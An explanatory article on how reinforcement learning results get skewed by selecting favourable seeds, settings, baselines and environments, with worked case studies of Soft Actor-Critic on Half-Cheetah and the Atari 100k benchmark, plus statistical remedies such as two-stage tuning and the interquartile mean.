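# Cherry picking and cherry planting in reinforcement learning results

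## How reinforcement learning algorithms are compared, and two ways to tilt the comparison

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play video games, control robots and steer balloons through the stratosphere. Theory alone can seldom show whether a new learning method beats older ones, so its inventor runs them all in simulated tasks and compares the scores.

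Two practices distort these comparisons. Cherry picking means reporting the favourable part of the results as if it were the whole. Cherry planting means adapting the task, knowingly or not, so that a favoured method does well on it.

### One agent in one maze

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a long guide to running sound experiments, begins with a small maze that is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

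The maze is the *environment*, a simulated task with its states (here, positions), actions, rewards, starting point and stopping rule. Each action shifts the position by a fixed amount plus a little random noise, and a move into a wall does nothing. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt at the task). All other moves earn 0.

The *agent* is the program that moves through the maze and learns. Its score for an episode is the *return*, the total reward it collects. Without a discount, every successful episode would score 1 however long it took, so the researchers multiply the reward by 0.99 for each step of delay. The quickest route takes 15 steps and earns about 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. An agent that takes 200 steps earns about 0.13.

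An *algorithm* is the procedure that produces agents. In the maze it is Expected Sarsa, which estimates how much reward each move will lead to from each position and corrects the estimates from experience. *Hyperparameters* are settings that someone must choose before training starts. One, the step size (0.1 in the maze), determines how far a single experience shifts an estimate. Another sets how often the agent moves at random to explore (a fifth of the time in the maze). An algorithm is *fully specified* once every hyperparameter has a value. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to a single laboratory rat and a fully specified algorithm to a subspecies.

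A *run* is one complete training of one agent, here 30,000 steps, and the *seed* is the number that fixes the randomness in it. A run is usually shown as a learning curve, which plots return against the number of steps the agent has taken. In the maze, the curve starts just below 0.2 because the agent happened to reach the goal in fewer than 200 steps. It then stays near zero because the next episode lasted so long that discounting removed almost all of the reward. Near the end, the agent reliably reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps, and the return stays between 0.84 and 0.86. The curve shows both how fast the agent learned and how good it became. Its average height, 0.827 in this run, combines the two into one number.

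### Why one run is not enough

Running the same algorithm with another random seed produces a different learning curve. Patterson and colleagues divide the causes into nature and nurture. Many agents store what they learn in a neural network whose initial weights are random, so two agents from the same algorithm differ by nature before either has taken a step. Nurture then adds to the difference through chance in the environment and in the agents' own choices. Because an agent generates its own training data, an early chance event changes the data it learns from later.

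The resulting spread can be large and lopsided. The same researchers trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car, a classic task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. They used DQN, a neural-network algorithm known for learning to play Atari games. The average final return was about −425, but the most common result was around −450 and a minority of agents reached about −250, so the average described neither group very well.

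Papers therefore average over several runs and usually draw a band around the average, a confidence interval. A common 95% version is

mean ± t × s / √n,

where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks: 1.962 for a thousand runs, 2.262 for ten, 4.303 for three. If the researchers repeated the whole experiment many times with fresh runs, about 95% of such bands would contain the algorithm's true average. That is all the band covers. It narrows towards nothing as runs accumulate, even if individual agents go on differing wildly. A reader who wants to know how a single agent is likely to fare needs a tolerance interval, a range that captures, say, 90% of all agents.

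The 95% confidence level also depends on assumptions. On PuddleWorld, another small task, about one DQN run in twenty goes very badly. A sample of ten runs will include no such failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), which makes the average too high and the interval too narrow. When Patterson and colleagues drew such a sample, four of the methods they tried for computing the interval missed the true average. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately.

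A more important assumption here is that the plot shows all the runs or a random sample of them. If someone trains twenty agents and plots only the best five, the formula still produces a band, probably a narrow one, and readers can't detect the selection from the plot.

### From a score to a claim

Researchers judge a new algorithm by comparing it with a *baseline*, an existing algorithm. They usually run both on a *benchmark*, a standard set of environments with rules for scoring. Versions of Mountain Car have existed since 1990. The Arcade Learning Environment, which gives programs access to around 60 Atari 2600 games, dates from 2013. In a typical paper, researchers run the new algorithm and a few baselines on the benchmark, with several seeds each, and report an improvement if the new algorithm's average score is higher.

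People care about a Mountain Car score because of what it suggests about other tasks. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), call this wider range of conditions the target distribution. They define evaluation overfitting as an algorithm doing well in the test and badly in the target distribution, which makes the comparison misleading.

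### The researcher owns the simulator

This risk exists throughout machine learning, but supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, is better protected. Researchers can tune on some of the examples and test on others they held back. Having limited data also helps, because a designer who cannot be sure what distribution the sample came from has to build something that would work across all the plausible ones.

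Neither protection carries over easily. An agent's actions determine what data it sees, so a fixed data set cannot replace the environment, and researchers test in a simulator instead. Patterson and colleagues add that experiments in online reinforcement learning test an algorithm as it learns, rather than a finished model. There is no separate training phase, and cross-validation, the standard way of choosing hyperparameters in supervised learning, has no obvious counterpart.

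Because a simulator can generate fresh data almost without limit, an agent gains little from memorising a particular sample. But the designer can also use the simulator to try any number of learning rates, starting values and ways of representing the state, and with every trial the designer learns more about the exact environment used in the test. Whiteson and colleagues give an extreme example: a program that already contains the best possible policy (a rule for choosing actions) for Mountain Car will outscore every competitor that has to learn one.

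Researchers who control a simulator can change it until a favoured algorithm looks good, whereas a chemist cannot change how acids behave to make a reagent look better. In a simulated maze, moving the start closer to the goal may take one line of code.

### Where picking and planting enter

Cherry picking leaves the task alone and acts on what reaches the reader. It can enter wherever an experiment yields more results than the paper reports:

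- **Runs.** The researcher averages the best seeds only, or replaces a run that failed with a new one.
- **Settings.** The researcher tries a hundred hyperparameter combinations and reports the highest score. Each score is a noisy estimate, so the highest will tend to be too high even if all hundred combinations are equally good. Statisticians call this maximisation bias.
- **Baselines.** The new algorithm gets months of tuning, while the old one runs with settings that somebody chose for a different task.
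- **Environments.** The new algorithm wins on six games out of ten, and the paper covers six games.
- **Measures and durations.** The researcher looks for the scoring rule, or the length of training, at which the new algorithm leads.

Cherry planting works on the environment, and any part of its definition will do:

- **Starting points.** Random starts place some episodes near the goal and spare the agent much of the exploring.
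- **Stopping rules.** A tight limit on episode length takes a stuck agent back to the start, which rescues it and also hides how badly it was stuck.
- **Rewards.** Extra reward along the way can lead a particular kind of learner to the goal.
- **Observations and actions.** The researcher decides how much the agent sees and which moves it has.
- **The task as a whole.** A new environment may contain just those difficulties that the new algorithm handles well.

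Some choices could count as either cherry picking or cherry planting. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) examined settings that control how an algorithm interacts with an Atari game, such as how many frames each action lasts and whether losing one life ends the episode. Both had a large effect on DQN's scores. By default, the popular libraries CleanRL and StableBaselines3 end the episode when a life is lost, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. A researcher who tries both rules and reports the better result is cherry picking. One who writes a new rule because the agent struggled under the existing ones is probably cherry planting. Many researchers have presumably never looked at this setting.

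Designing a task for a specific purpose can be legitimate. A *diagnostic environment* is a small task that isolates one stated property of an algorithm. To test memory, for example, a researcher might build a grid in which the agent has to remember that pressing a button unlocked a reward. The researcher states the purpose openly and makes claims only about the property tested. It becomes cherry planting when the researcher presents a task that suits the algorithm as a neutral test of general ability.

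Writers on methodology have described cherry planting under other names. Patterson and colleagues warn against "co-evolving" environments and algorithms, where fixes to a task gradually favour the algorithm that prompted them. Castro sees experimenter bias in many recent environment suites that reinforcement learning researchers built for their own research. He considers it an advantage of the Atari games that professional designers made them for people to enjoy.

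Cherry planting can also happen without anyone intending it. *Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) describes how this occurs with search algorithms, such as those that check whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. Hooker observed that test problems usually first appear in a paper introducing a new algorithm, and that the paper would not have been published unless the algorithm did well on most of them. Benchmarks therefore tend to consist of problems that existing algorithms already solve. Later algorithms with different strengths score badly on these problems and are less likely to be published, so the benchmark eventually influences which algorithms are designed.

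### Environment overfitting

In the last step of Hooker's account, the algorithms adapt to the tasks, which is the reverse of planting. Whiteson and colleagues call this *environment overfitting* when a designer customises a single algorithm so closely to the test environment that it performs poorly in other environments for which it was intended.

Suppose a maze's shortest path mostly turns right. A designer who sets the agent's initial estimates to favour right turns has overfitted the algorithm to the maze. Cherry planting would instead mean leaving the algorithm alone and redrawing the walls so that the path runs where the agent already tends to go. Both changes raise the score, but neither gives a reason to expect a gain in any other maze.

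Whiteson and colleagues distinguish *fitting* from *overfitting* to show that specialisation is not harmful in itself. Fitting means customising an algorithm to do better on the target distribution, even if it does worse on environments outside it. Overfitting means customising it to do better on the evaluation, even if it does worse on the target distribution. An algorithm that solves mazes but plays poker badly is a good fit if its designer promised an algorithm for mazes. Whiteson and colleagues also argue that the target distribution will typically contain more than one environment, because with only one there would be nothing about it left to learn, and a planning method could compute the solution directly. To prevent overfitting, they propose testing on environments drawn at random from the target distribution.

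The same standard applies to changes to a task. A longer time limit may make a simulation more or less like the jobs people have in mind, and nobody can tell which until the researcher says what those jobs are. Whiteson and colleagues model evaluation as an interaction between a designer who builds the agent and an evaluator who tests it. In most papers one team does both, which makes cherry planting so easy.

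It also makes planting easy to do without noticing. Whiteson and colleagues assume a designer who cares only about the score so that they can find tests even such a person could not manipulate, but they write that actual bias is "typically implicit and unintentional". Patterson and colleagues describe how bias builds up when the inventor of an algorithm spends months tuning it, finding environments where it does well and discarding others, and gives no baseline the same attention. Hooker also took care not to question the integrity of people who collect and use benchmark problems. A tilted comparison is weak evidence of bad faith on its own.

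## Picking the runs: Soft Actor-Critic on Half-Cheetah

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm for controlling robots, in 2018, and many later papers use it as a baseline. The group compared it with other algorithms using five runs for each, as was usual. Patterson and colleagues later repeated one part of the comparison with 30 runs. They got a different result and needed several attempts to come close to the original one.

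### The published result

SAC trains an *actor*, a neural network that chooses actions, and *critics*, networks that estimate how much reward will follow. Most algorithms maximise reward alone. SAC maximises, at each step,

reward + α × entropy,

where entropy measures how random the actor's choice is and α sets how much that randomness counts. The bonus discourages the agent from settling too early on one way of moving.

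In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested their algorithm on several simulated robots, including Half-Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner with six motorised joints that earns reward for moving forward. One of the baselines was DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), an older algorithm whose actor always picks the same action in the same state, so it needs added noise to explore. They trained five agents per algorithm and tested each one after every 1,000 steps. They plotted the average as a line and shaded the area between the worst and the best of the five.

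SAC beat DDPG on Half-Cheetah. The researchers also described SAC as very stable, "achieving very similar performance across different random seeds". They supported this claim with separate evidence from a harder task, a humanoid robot with 21 action dimensions. They plotted five individual runs of SAC and five of a variant without the randomness bonus, and the SAC runs stayed much closer together.

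### Thirty runs instead of five

Patterson and colleagues trained 30 SAC agents on Half-Cheetah using the original team's released code and the settings listed in its paper. The agents' average was lower than the published one, and the gap between the worst and best was wider.

They then read the code more closely and found three features that the paper did not mention. Some versions of the actor used regularisation, a penalty that keeps a network from taking extreme values. Many examples rescaled actions to the permitted range. Several also had the agent choose actions at random, instead of using its network, for the first 10,000 steps. The first two features do not affect the kind of actor used in the paper, so the researchers suspected the third. When they turned on the random phase, the average of 30 runs closely matched the published curve, although the shading was still wider.

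The random phase probably helps because SAC learns from stored past experience, and random actions make that experience more varied than an untrained actor would. The phase has since become an openly stated setting. *OffCon³* (Ball and Roberts, 2021) lists the 10,000 random steps among the settings for its versions of SAC and TD3, a refinement of DDPG.

The last attempt was to select the best seeds. Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017) had pointed out in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* that several well-known code libraries contained routines for finding the best random seed. Their example came from RLLab, the library that supplied the DDPG baseline for the SAC paper, and the routine also works with the SAC code. Patterson and colleagues called such a search bad practice and ran one only to see whether it would reproduce the result.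 They trained 30 agents and plotted the best five. With the random phase on, this curve was closer to the published one than any of their earlier attempts, in both its height and its narrow shading.

### The baseline's disadvantages

SAC's lead also depended on how well DDPG was set up. The SAC paper did not list DDPG's settings, so Patterson and colleagues pieced them together from hints on the original team's code page.

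They found a possible bug in RLLab's *wrapper*, the layer of code between the algorithm and the simulator. A Half-Cheetah episode stops after 1,000 steps only because time runs out, so the critic should still count the reward the robot would have earned if it had kept running. The wrapper can treat the cutoff as a true ending, with no future reward, even when the user has turned this behaviour off. Suppose an agent earns 5 points per step and discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step. At the cutoff, its future reward is worth about 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500 points, but the critic learns a value of zero.

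DDPG performed differently with the RLLab wrapper than with the SAC team's wrapper, possibly because of this bug. It is unclear which wrapper the original team used for DDPG, so the researchers could say only that DDPG may have been at a significant disadvantage.

Finally, they gave DDPG settings tuned for it from the Spinning Up library and replaced its drifting exploration noise with independent Gaussian noise. With 30 runs each and no random phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. The random phase improved both algorithms significantly.

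DDPG's strength here should not have been very surprising, because *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) had already compared it with three other algorithms on Half-Cheetah. DDPG came first with an average of 5,037, against 3,888 for the runner-up, though it did much worse on less stable robots. The SAC paper made its strongest claims about harder tasks such as the humanoid, on which DDPG made no progress. The re-examination did not cover those tasks.

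### What choosing the best runs does to a score

The effect of seed selection can be calculated. Suppose an algorithm's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A researcher trains n agents and reports the average of the best k. On average, the reported figure will be

μ + c × σ,

where c depends only on n and k. With 30 agents, the five highest scores lie on average 2.04, 1.62, 1.36, 1.18 and 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so c is about 1.45. For the single best of five runs, c is about 1.16.

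For an example in Half-Cheetah returns, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, trained DDPG ten times and found a mean of 3,690 and a standard deviation of 1,086. If those were the true values, a researcher could expect the following:

| Runs plotted | Average score | Gap between worst and best plotted run |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs, all reported | 3,690 | 2,500 |
| Thirty runs, all reported | 3,690 | 4,400 |
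| Best five of thirty | 5,260 | 1,100 |
| Best one of five | 4,950 | none |

Choosing five seeds out of 30 adds about 1,570 points, nearly as much as a real change to the algorithm added in the same study. The changed algorithm, a variant of DDPG that explores by adding noise to the network's weights, averaged 5,323 points over ten runs.

Selection also makes the result look more certain. The usual 95% confidence interval around the best five runs would go from roughly 4,700 to 5,800, far above the true mean of 3,690. The multipliers are approximate because real scores are seldom exactly normal, and the DDPG scores seemed to form two clusters.

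Because the gain is proportional to σ, picking seeds helps erratic algorithms most. If two algorithms have the same mean but standard deviations of 500 and 1,500, reporting the best five of 30 seeds for both will make the more erratic one appear to lead by about 1,450 points.

Selecting runs for only one algorithm can reverse a real ranking. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) ran SAC and TD3 192 times each on Half-Cheetah, and SAC led by 0.93 standard deviations on average. Reporting the best five of 30 runs for TD3, with no selection for SAC, would put TD3 ahead.

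Someone who needs one working robot controller could reasonably train 30 and keep the best. Henderson and colleagues allow this for algorithms in which seed selection is explicitly a step. But it takes 30 times as much training, which matters for an algorithm such as SAC whose main appeal is learning from little experience. The researcher would also have to give each baseline 30 attempts and test the chosen agent again on new episodes.

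### Whether the original team chose its seeds

The re-examination does not show that Haarnoja and colleagues selected their seeds, and there are innocent explanations for each part of the discrepancy.

The random phase alone restored the curve's height, so seed selection is not needed to explain it. Omitting the phase from the paper was a gap in reporting, but others found it in the code the team had published.

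The narrow shading is weaker evidence than it looks. Shading from the worst to the best agent tends to widen with more runs, and the table shows that 30 ordinary runs should span nearly twice as much as five. Patterson and colleagues mention this explanation. Chance could account for the rest of the difference. If scores are normally distributed, about one in 20 ordinary groups of five will span no more than the best five of 30 typically do.

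*CRAX* (2026), which introduces test environments for safe reinforcement learning, contains a real example of such luck. On two of its tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, giving a tight estimate that the next 17 runs contradicted.

The seed-search routine in RLLab shows only that the original team could have searched for seeds. A team could also do so unintentionally, because automatic tuning software tries many combinations of settings and keeps the best, and it will pick seeds too if the seed is one of those settings. In a footnote to their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues remind readers that "the random seed is not an hyperparameter."

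DDPG's disadvantages have similar explanations. The possible bug was in a library that other people wrote, and the evidence for Gaussian noise appeared at about the same time as the SAC paper. Only the SAC team's own records could show how many agents the team trained.

### Earlier warnings

Islam and colleagues documented the problem before SAC appeared. They trained TRPO, another standard algorithm, ten times on Half-Cheetah with the same settings, split the runs at random into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, averaged over all of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups do not really differ. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the same procedure found no significant difference (p = 0.18).

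Henderson and colleagues present the Half-Cheetah experiment with identical figures, and the two papers share several authors, so the two reports should count as one piece of evidence. The experiment also uses only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so it proves that a misleading split can happen, but not how often.

In 2018, Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests find false differences between runs of the same algorithm. They took 42 runs of DDPG with identical settings, repeatedly drew two random groups and tested whether the groups differed. With five runs per group, one common test found a difference about 10% of the time, twice its nominal rate of 5%. The rate for Welch's t-test was slightly above 5%. They had seen this error earlier when they compared DDPG with an exact copy of itself, using five seeds each. They got p = 0.031 and an estimated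 lead of 259 to 1,564 points for one copy.

A 5% error rate applies to each comparison. If there is no real difference, a team that repeats a five-run comparison ten times with fresh seeds has about a 40% chance of getting at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Too few runs can also hide real improvements. When the same researchers compared the two versions of DDPG described above, they calculated that five runs each gave a 51% chance of missing a true difference of 1,382 points. Ten runs each cut that to 19%. They warned against basing such a calculation on five pilot runs, because small samples tend to understate the spread, and recommended at least 20. In one of their examples, a team that needed 17 runs could conclude it needed only seven.

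Similarly, in the 2019 comparison of SAC and TD3, a researcher would need 10 to 15 runs of each algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between their averages. With five runs, the difference would have to be three to four times as large.

In 2017, few papers came near those numbers. Every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own. They also wrote that it was "not uncommon" for researchers to select the top few trials from a larger number, and cited papers from 2016 and 2017 as examples. Since they could cite these papers, the selection was presumably visible to any reader. Some researchers seem to have considered it normal to report the average of the best runs.

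### Runs that fail

Sometimes training breaks down completely. The numbers in the network grow without limit, or the agent gets permanently stuck. Researchers may be tempted to treat this as a technical fault and leave the run out, or to restart it with another seed.

Suppose nine runs score about 3,000 and one scores about 0. The average of the ten is about 2,700. Dropping the failed run raises the average to about 3,000 and removes most of the spread. Replacing the failed run with a successful one has the same effect and is harder to notice, because the paper can still report ten runs.

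Patterson and colleagues advise against both and recommend finding out why the run failed. The settings may have been too aggressive, in which case the failure is part of the algorithm's performance. Or the agent may have learned so well that it broke the simulator. They contrast this with animal research, where scientists often exclude animals that perform very poorly. Biologists have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, but reinforcement learning has no comparable knowledge to justify excluding runs.

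The practice may have affected results for TD3, one of SAC's main rivals. The papers that introduced SAC and TD3 each reported that their own algorithm was better. Ball and Roberts ran both with matched settings, using five seeds on each of four robots. SAC did better on Half-Cheetah, TD3 did better on Hopper, and the other two robots showed no significant difference. They write that the original TD3 code discards "failure" seeds, while theirs keeps them. They suggest this may be why their version does not always outperform the original, especially on unstable robots such as Hopper.

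Excluding runs is less of a problem when researchers set the rule beforehand and report how many runs it removed. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes 21 agents trained on Half-Cheetah and a method for detecting when something has disturbed them. The researchers excluded five agents from the detection analysis because the agents' scores were too unstable before the disturbance to set a reliable threshold under the predefined protocol. Readers can see that the results apply only to the 16 steadier agents.

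### How many runs papers report now

Small samples still seem to be common. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, found that 38 did not discuss repeated training runs or the variation between them, six considered variation in part, and 22 analysed it over several runs. According to the survey, papers on deep reinforcement learning often report five runs or fewer. *SoK* recommends at least five, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

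These figures come from one applied field, where many researchers use existing algorithms to solve security problems. Researchers who develop new algorithms may be more careful, so the proportions may not hold for reinforcement learning as a whole.

Readers also can't tell from the number of runs in a paper how many the researchers trained. One remedy is to choose the seeds before training starts, as Henderson and colleagues did, using the same five preset seeds in all their experiments.

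Faster simulators have made it practical to run more seeds. *CRAX* used 20 seeds on each of eight environments, with 500 million steps per run. With three seeds, it was unclear for most of training which method was ahead. The average relative width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. The paper concluded that further seeds add little on most tasks, but it still used ten for its main results. With ten, the intervals were about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

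## Picking the settings and the baseline: the Atari 100k benchmark

A researcher who reports every seed can still bias a comparison through the choice of hyperparameters for the new algorithm and the baselines. The Atari 100k benchmark is a well-documented example because several groups reran its first comparison.

### Two hours of play

The older standard for Atari is 200 million frames of training per game. Each action lasts four frames, so this is 50 million steps, or about 39 days of non-stop play. People learn the same games in minutes. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) therefore tested what an agent could learn from 100,000 steps, a little under two hours of play. It used 26 games on which its algorithm or an existing one did better than chance.

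Atari games score on very different scales, so researchers usually convert each score:

(agent − random player) / (average human − random player).

Each game's score is scaled so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. The usual headline figure on Atari 100k is the median of these scores over the 26 games.

Kaiser and colleagues built SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning), which learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next screen and reward from the last four screens and the chosen action. The agent plays the real game for 6,400 steps, trains the world model on what it saw, and then practises inside the model for about 800,000 steps. It repeats this loop 15 times, for a total of about 100,000 real steps and 15.2 million imagined ones.

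The main baseline was Rainbow, which combines DQN with several later improvements. On more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to match SimPLe's score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as much. The researchers concluded that learning a world model made the agent far more data-efficient.

### Retuning Rainbow

Rainbow's inventors had tuned it for 200 million frames, and Kaiser and colleagues knew this would put it at a disadvantage. They searched over five of its hyperparameters, trying up to 96 combinations with five agents each, which is more tuning than many baselines get. But they searched on a single game, Pong, and trained for a million steps, ten times the benchmark's length. The tuned Rainbow averaged 20.6 points on Pong out of a possible 21 after a million steps, but −19.5 after 100,000, close to a random player's −20.4.

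This search selected settings that suited long training. Rainbow stores its experience in a memory and learns from random samples of it, a technique called *experience replay*. With these settings, it collected 20,000 steps, a fifth of the budget, before it started learning. It then updated its network once every four steps, for a total of about 20,000 updates.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides of DeepMind adapted Rainbow to the short benchmark in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). Their Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER) started learning after 1,600 steps and updated after every step, for about 98,000 updates. It looked 20 steps ahead instead of three when estimating future reward, and used a smaller network and a higher learning rate. DER matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It beat SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games. When the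 researchers changed one setting at a time, update frequency mattered most.

They had expected something like this on theoretical grounds. If a world model is perfect, and the agent uses it only to imagine what follows from situations it has already seen, the model produces the same experience that the memory already holds. An imperfect model used this way should do no better than replay, and it takes much more computation.

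Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, described the problem using the ratio of network updates to steps in the real game. Ordinary DQN makes a quarter of an update per step. SimPLe's imagined practice would amount to about 31 updates per step if its learner were DQN. Kielak raised Rainbow's ratio to eight, and this "overtrained" Rainbow beat the Rainbow of Kaiser and colleagues on all 26 games. It beat SimPLe on 13 games and lost on the other 13. It also trained in a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

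Kielak found the same thing with an algorithm called Episodic Backward Update, which replays whole episodes from the end to the start. It beat standard DQN on 20 of 25 games, but on only 14 once DQN could also update after every step.

The retuned baselines had some advantages too. Kielak chose the ratio of eight because it gave the best results, and DER was compared with SimPLe's first version, which it beat by 17 games to nine. Kaiser and colleagues later improved SimPLe by training its world model for longer, after which SimPLe and DER won 13 games each. They acknowledged in the final version of their paper that the retuned algorithms were on a par with SimPLe. SimPLe was still an early demonstration that an agent could learn many Atari games inside a learned model, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that using a model made it more data-efficient than using replay.

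### Untuned baselines and the designer's curse

Kaiser and colleagues worked hard on their baseline but still underestimated how well it could perform. Patterson and colleagues use the term "designer's curse" for the problem that inventors know their new algorithm better than its baselines.

Patterson and colleagues imagine a researcher who has invented an algorithm called DeepQ and compares it with a downloaded copy of DQN on Lunar Lander, a small task in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The copy's default settings suited some other environment, and DeepQ beats it easily. When Patterson and colleagues retuned DQN for Lunar Lander, its performance improved greatly, and the comparison no longer showed that DeepQ was much better.

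The problem is worse for papers claiming that a new algorithm fixes a weakness in an old one. The researcher needs only one good setting to show that the new algorithm works, but has to rule out every reasonable setting to show that the old one fails. A fair experiment should therefore put more effort into the baseline than into the new algorithm.

Patterson and colleagues suggest testing a baseline in the environment where its inventors tuned it, to take advantage of their bias toward their own algorithm. They add that settings should be kept with the environment they were tuned for, since SAC tuned for Half-Cheetah is likely to do badly on Mountain Car. Atari 100k shows that training length should match too, because it used games that Rainbow's inventors had used, but with training 500 times shorter.

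### Why the best of many settings scores too high

An untuned baseline scores below its potential, while maximisation bias pushes up the score of an algorithm whose inventor tried many settings.

Suppose a researcher tries several settings and computes the average score Ḡₕ over the runs with each setting h. The researcher then reports the highest average. Its expected value satisfies

E[maxₕ Ḡₕ] ≥ maxₕ E[Ḡₕ].

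The right-hand side is the true average of the best setting. The inequality holds because, in every repetition of the experiment, the highest measured average is at least as high as the measured average for that setting, so the expected value of the highest average is at least as high as that setting's true average. The two sides are equal only if the same setting has the highest measured average, or ties for it, every time.

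The size of the bias is easiest to calculate when the settings make no difference at all. Suppose 100 settings all have the same true average μ, and single runs vary around it with standard deviation σ. An average over five runs varies less, by σ/√5, or about 0.45σ. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The reported score is therefore too high by about

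2.51 × 0.45σ ≈ 1.1σ.

A baseline that runs with one setting gains nothing, so the new algorithm seems to lead by 1.1σ even if the two are identical. With the spread that Colas and colleagues measured for DDPG on Half-Cheetah, this is a lead of about 1,200 points. More runs per setting shrink the bias, and more settings increase it:

| Settings tried | Bias with 5 runs each | Bias with 30 runs each |
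|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.7σ | 0.3σ |
| 100 | 1.1σ | 0.5σ |
| 1,000 | 1.4σ | 0.6σ |

In a real search, some settings are better than others, so the top setting usually wins partly because it is good and partly by luck. If one setting is far better than the rest, it will nearly always win, and the selection bias almost disappears.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Atari 100k that came close to the idealised case. The SUNRISE team had tried eight settings of their algorithm with three runs each and reported the best setting for each game separately. Agarwal and colleagues applied this procedure to DER, varying a dummy hyperparameter that has no effect on the algorithm, and found that it could explain much of SUNRISE's improvement over DER. By the calculation above, picking the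 best of eight identical settings with three runs each adds about 0.8σ to the score on every game.

The developers of another algorithm, CURL, evaluated its agents ten times during training and reported the highest result. Scores go up and down during training, so the best of ten evaluations tends to exceed the last one. CURL's published median was higher than DER's, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, DER scored far higher.

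Some evaluation protocols differ in ways other than taking a maximum. DrQ trains on slightly altered copies of the game images. During evaluation, its code made the agent move at random 5% of the time, instead of the standard 0.1%. Agarwal and colleagues ran DrQ both ways and reported the results separately.

### Two-stage tuning

The usual remedy for maximisation bias is to measure the chosen setting with new runs. The researcher first tries every setting with a few runs and picks the best, then runs that setting again with fresh seeds, preferably many more of them, and reports only the new runs. Luck in the first runs doesn't affect the new ones, so the new average is an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's expected score.

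Patterson and colleagues consider this much better than tuning by hand or reporting the first stage, but they point out that it discards the first-stage runs and doesn't account for the possibility that the first stage picked the wrong setting. If a researcher uses ten runs per setting to choose and 100 to measure, the final confidence interval will be narrow, but it will describe only the chosen setting. If another setting is truly better, the result understates what the algorithm can do, and readers can't tell this from the interval.

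They could expose this uncertainty by repeating the whole search many times with new seeds. With 100 settings, ten runs each and 100 repetitions, this would take 100,000 runs. Their alternative, *bootstrapped two-stage tuning*, trains only the first 1,000. For each setting, the computer draws ten times at random from that setting's ten runs, allowing repeats, and averages the results. It records the highest average over all settings, then repeats the whole procedure many times. The researcher reports the mean and spread of the recorded values.

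The spread now includes the uncertainty about which setting is best. But the mean is still an average of maxima, and resampling adds noise to each of them. With 100 identical settings and ten runs each, a single search overstates the score by about 0.8σ, and the resampled version overstates it by about 1.1σ. The method is therefore safer for comparing two algorithms treated the same way than for estimating the score of either one. An unbiased score still requires fresh runs.

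Whatever the tuning method, Patterson and colleagues want each algorithm to be tried with the same number of settings. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and another has two, the first might get six values, and the second might get three values of one combined with two values of the other. When software does the search, each algorithm should get the same number of trials, steps and seeds.

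### A hundred runs per game

Agarwal and colleagues also asked how reliable the published medians on Atari 100k were. Most papers had used three or five runs per game, but Agarwal's team trained five algorithms and the second version of DrQ 100 times on each of the 26 games, and ran DER another 100 times per game. The 18,200 runs took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

With so many runs, they could simulate what a small study might have found. They drew, for example, five runs per game at random, computed the median, and repeated this 100,000 times. Some published medians were far above or below the average median of these simulated studies. DER may be better than Kielak's overtrained Rainbow, although its published figures were worse.

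The differences papers reported were often smaller than the noise. SPR, one of the newest of the five, improved on DrQ's median by about 0.08 on average. But SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, because the median of noisy averages is a biased estimate. With five runs each, the interval for SPR's lead over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that reliable comparisons of medians would need 50 to 100 runs per game, which few teams have the computing resources for.

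They therefore recommended a different summary, the *interquartile mean*. The researcher pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, this means averaging the middle 130 of 260 scores.

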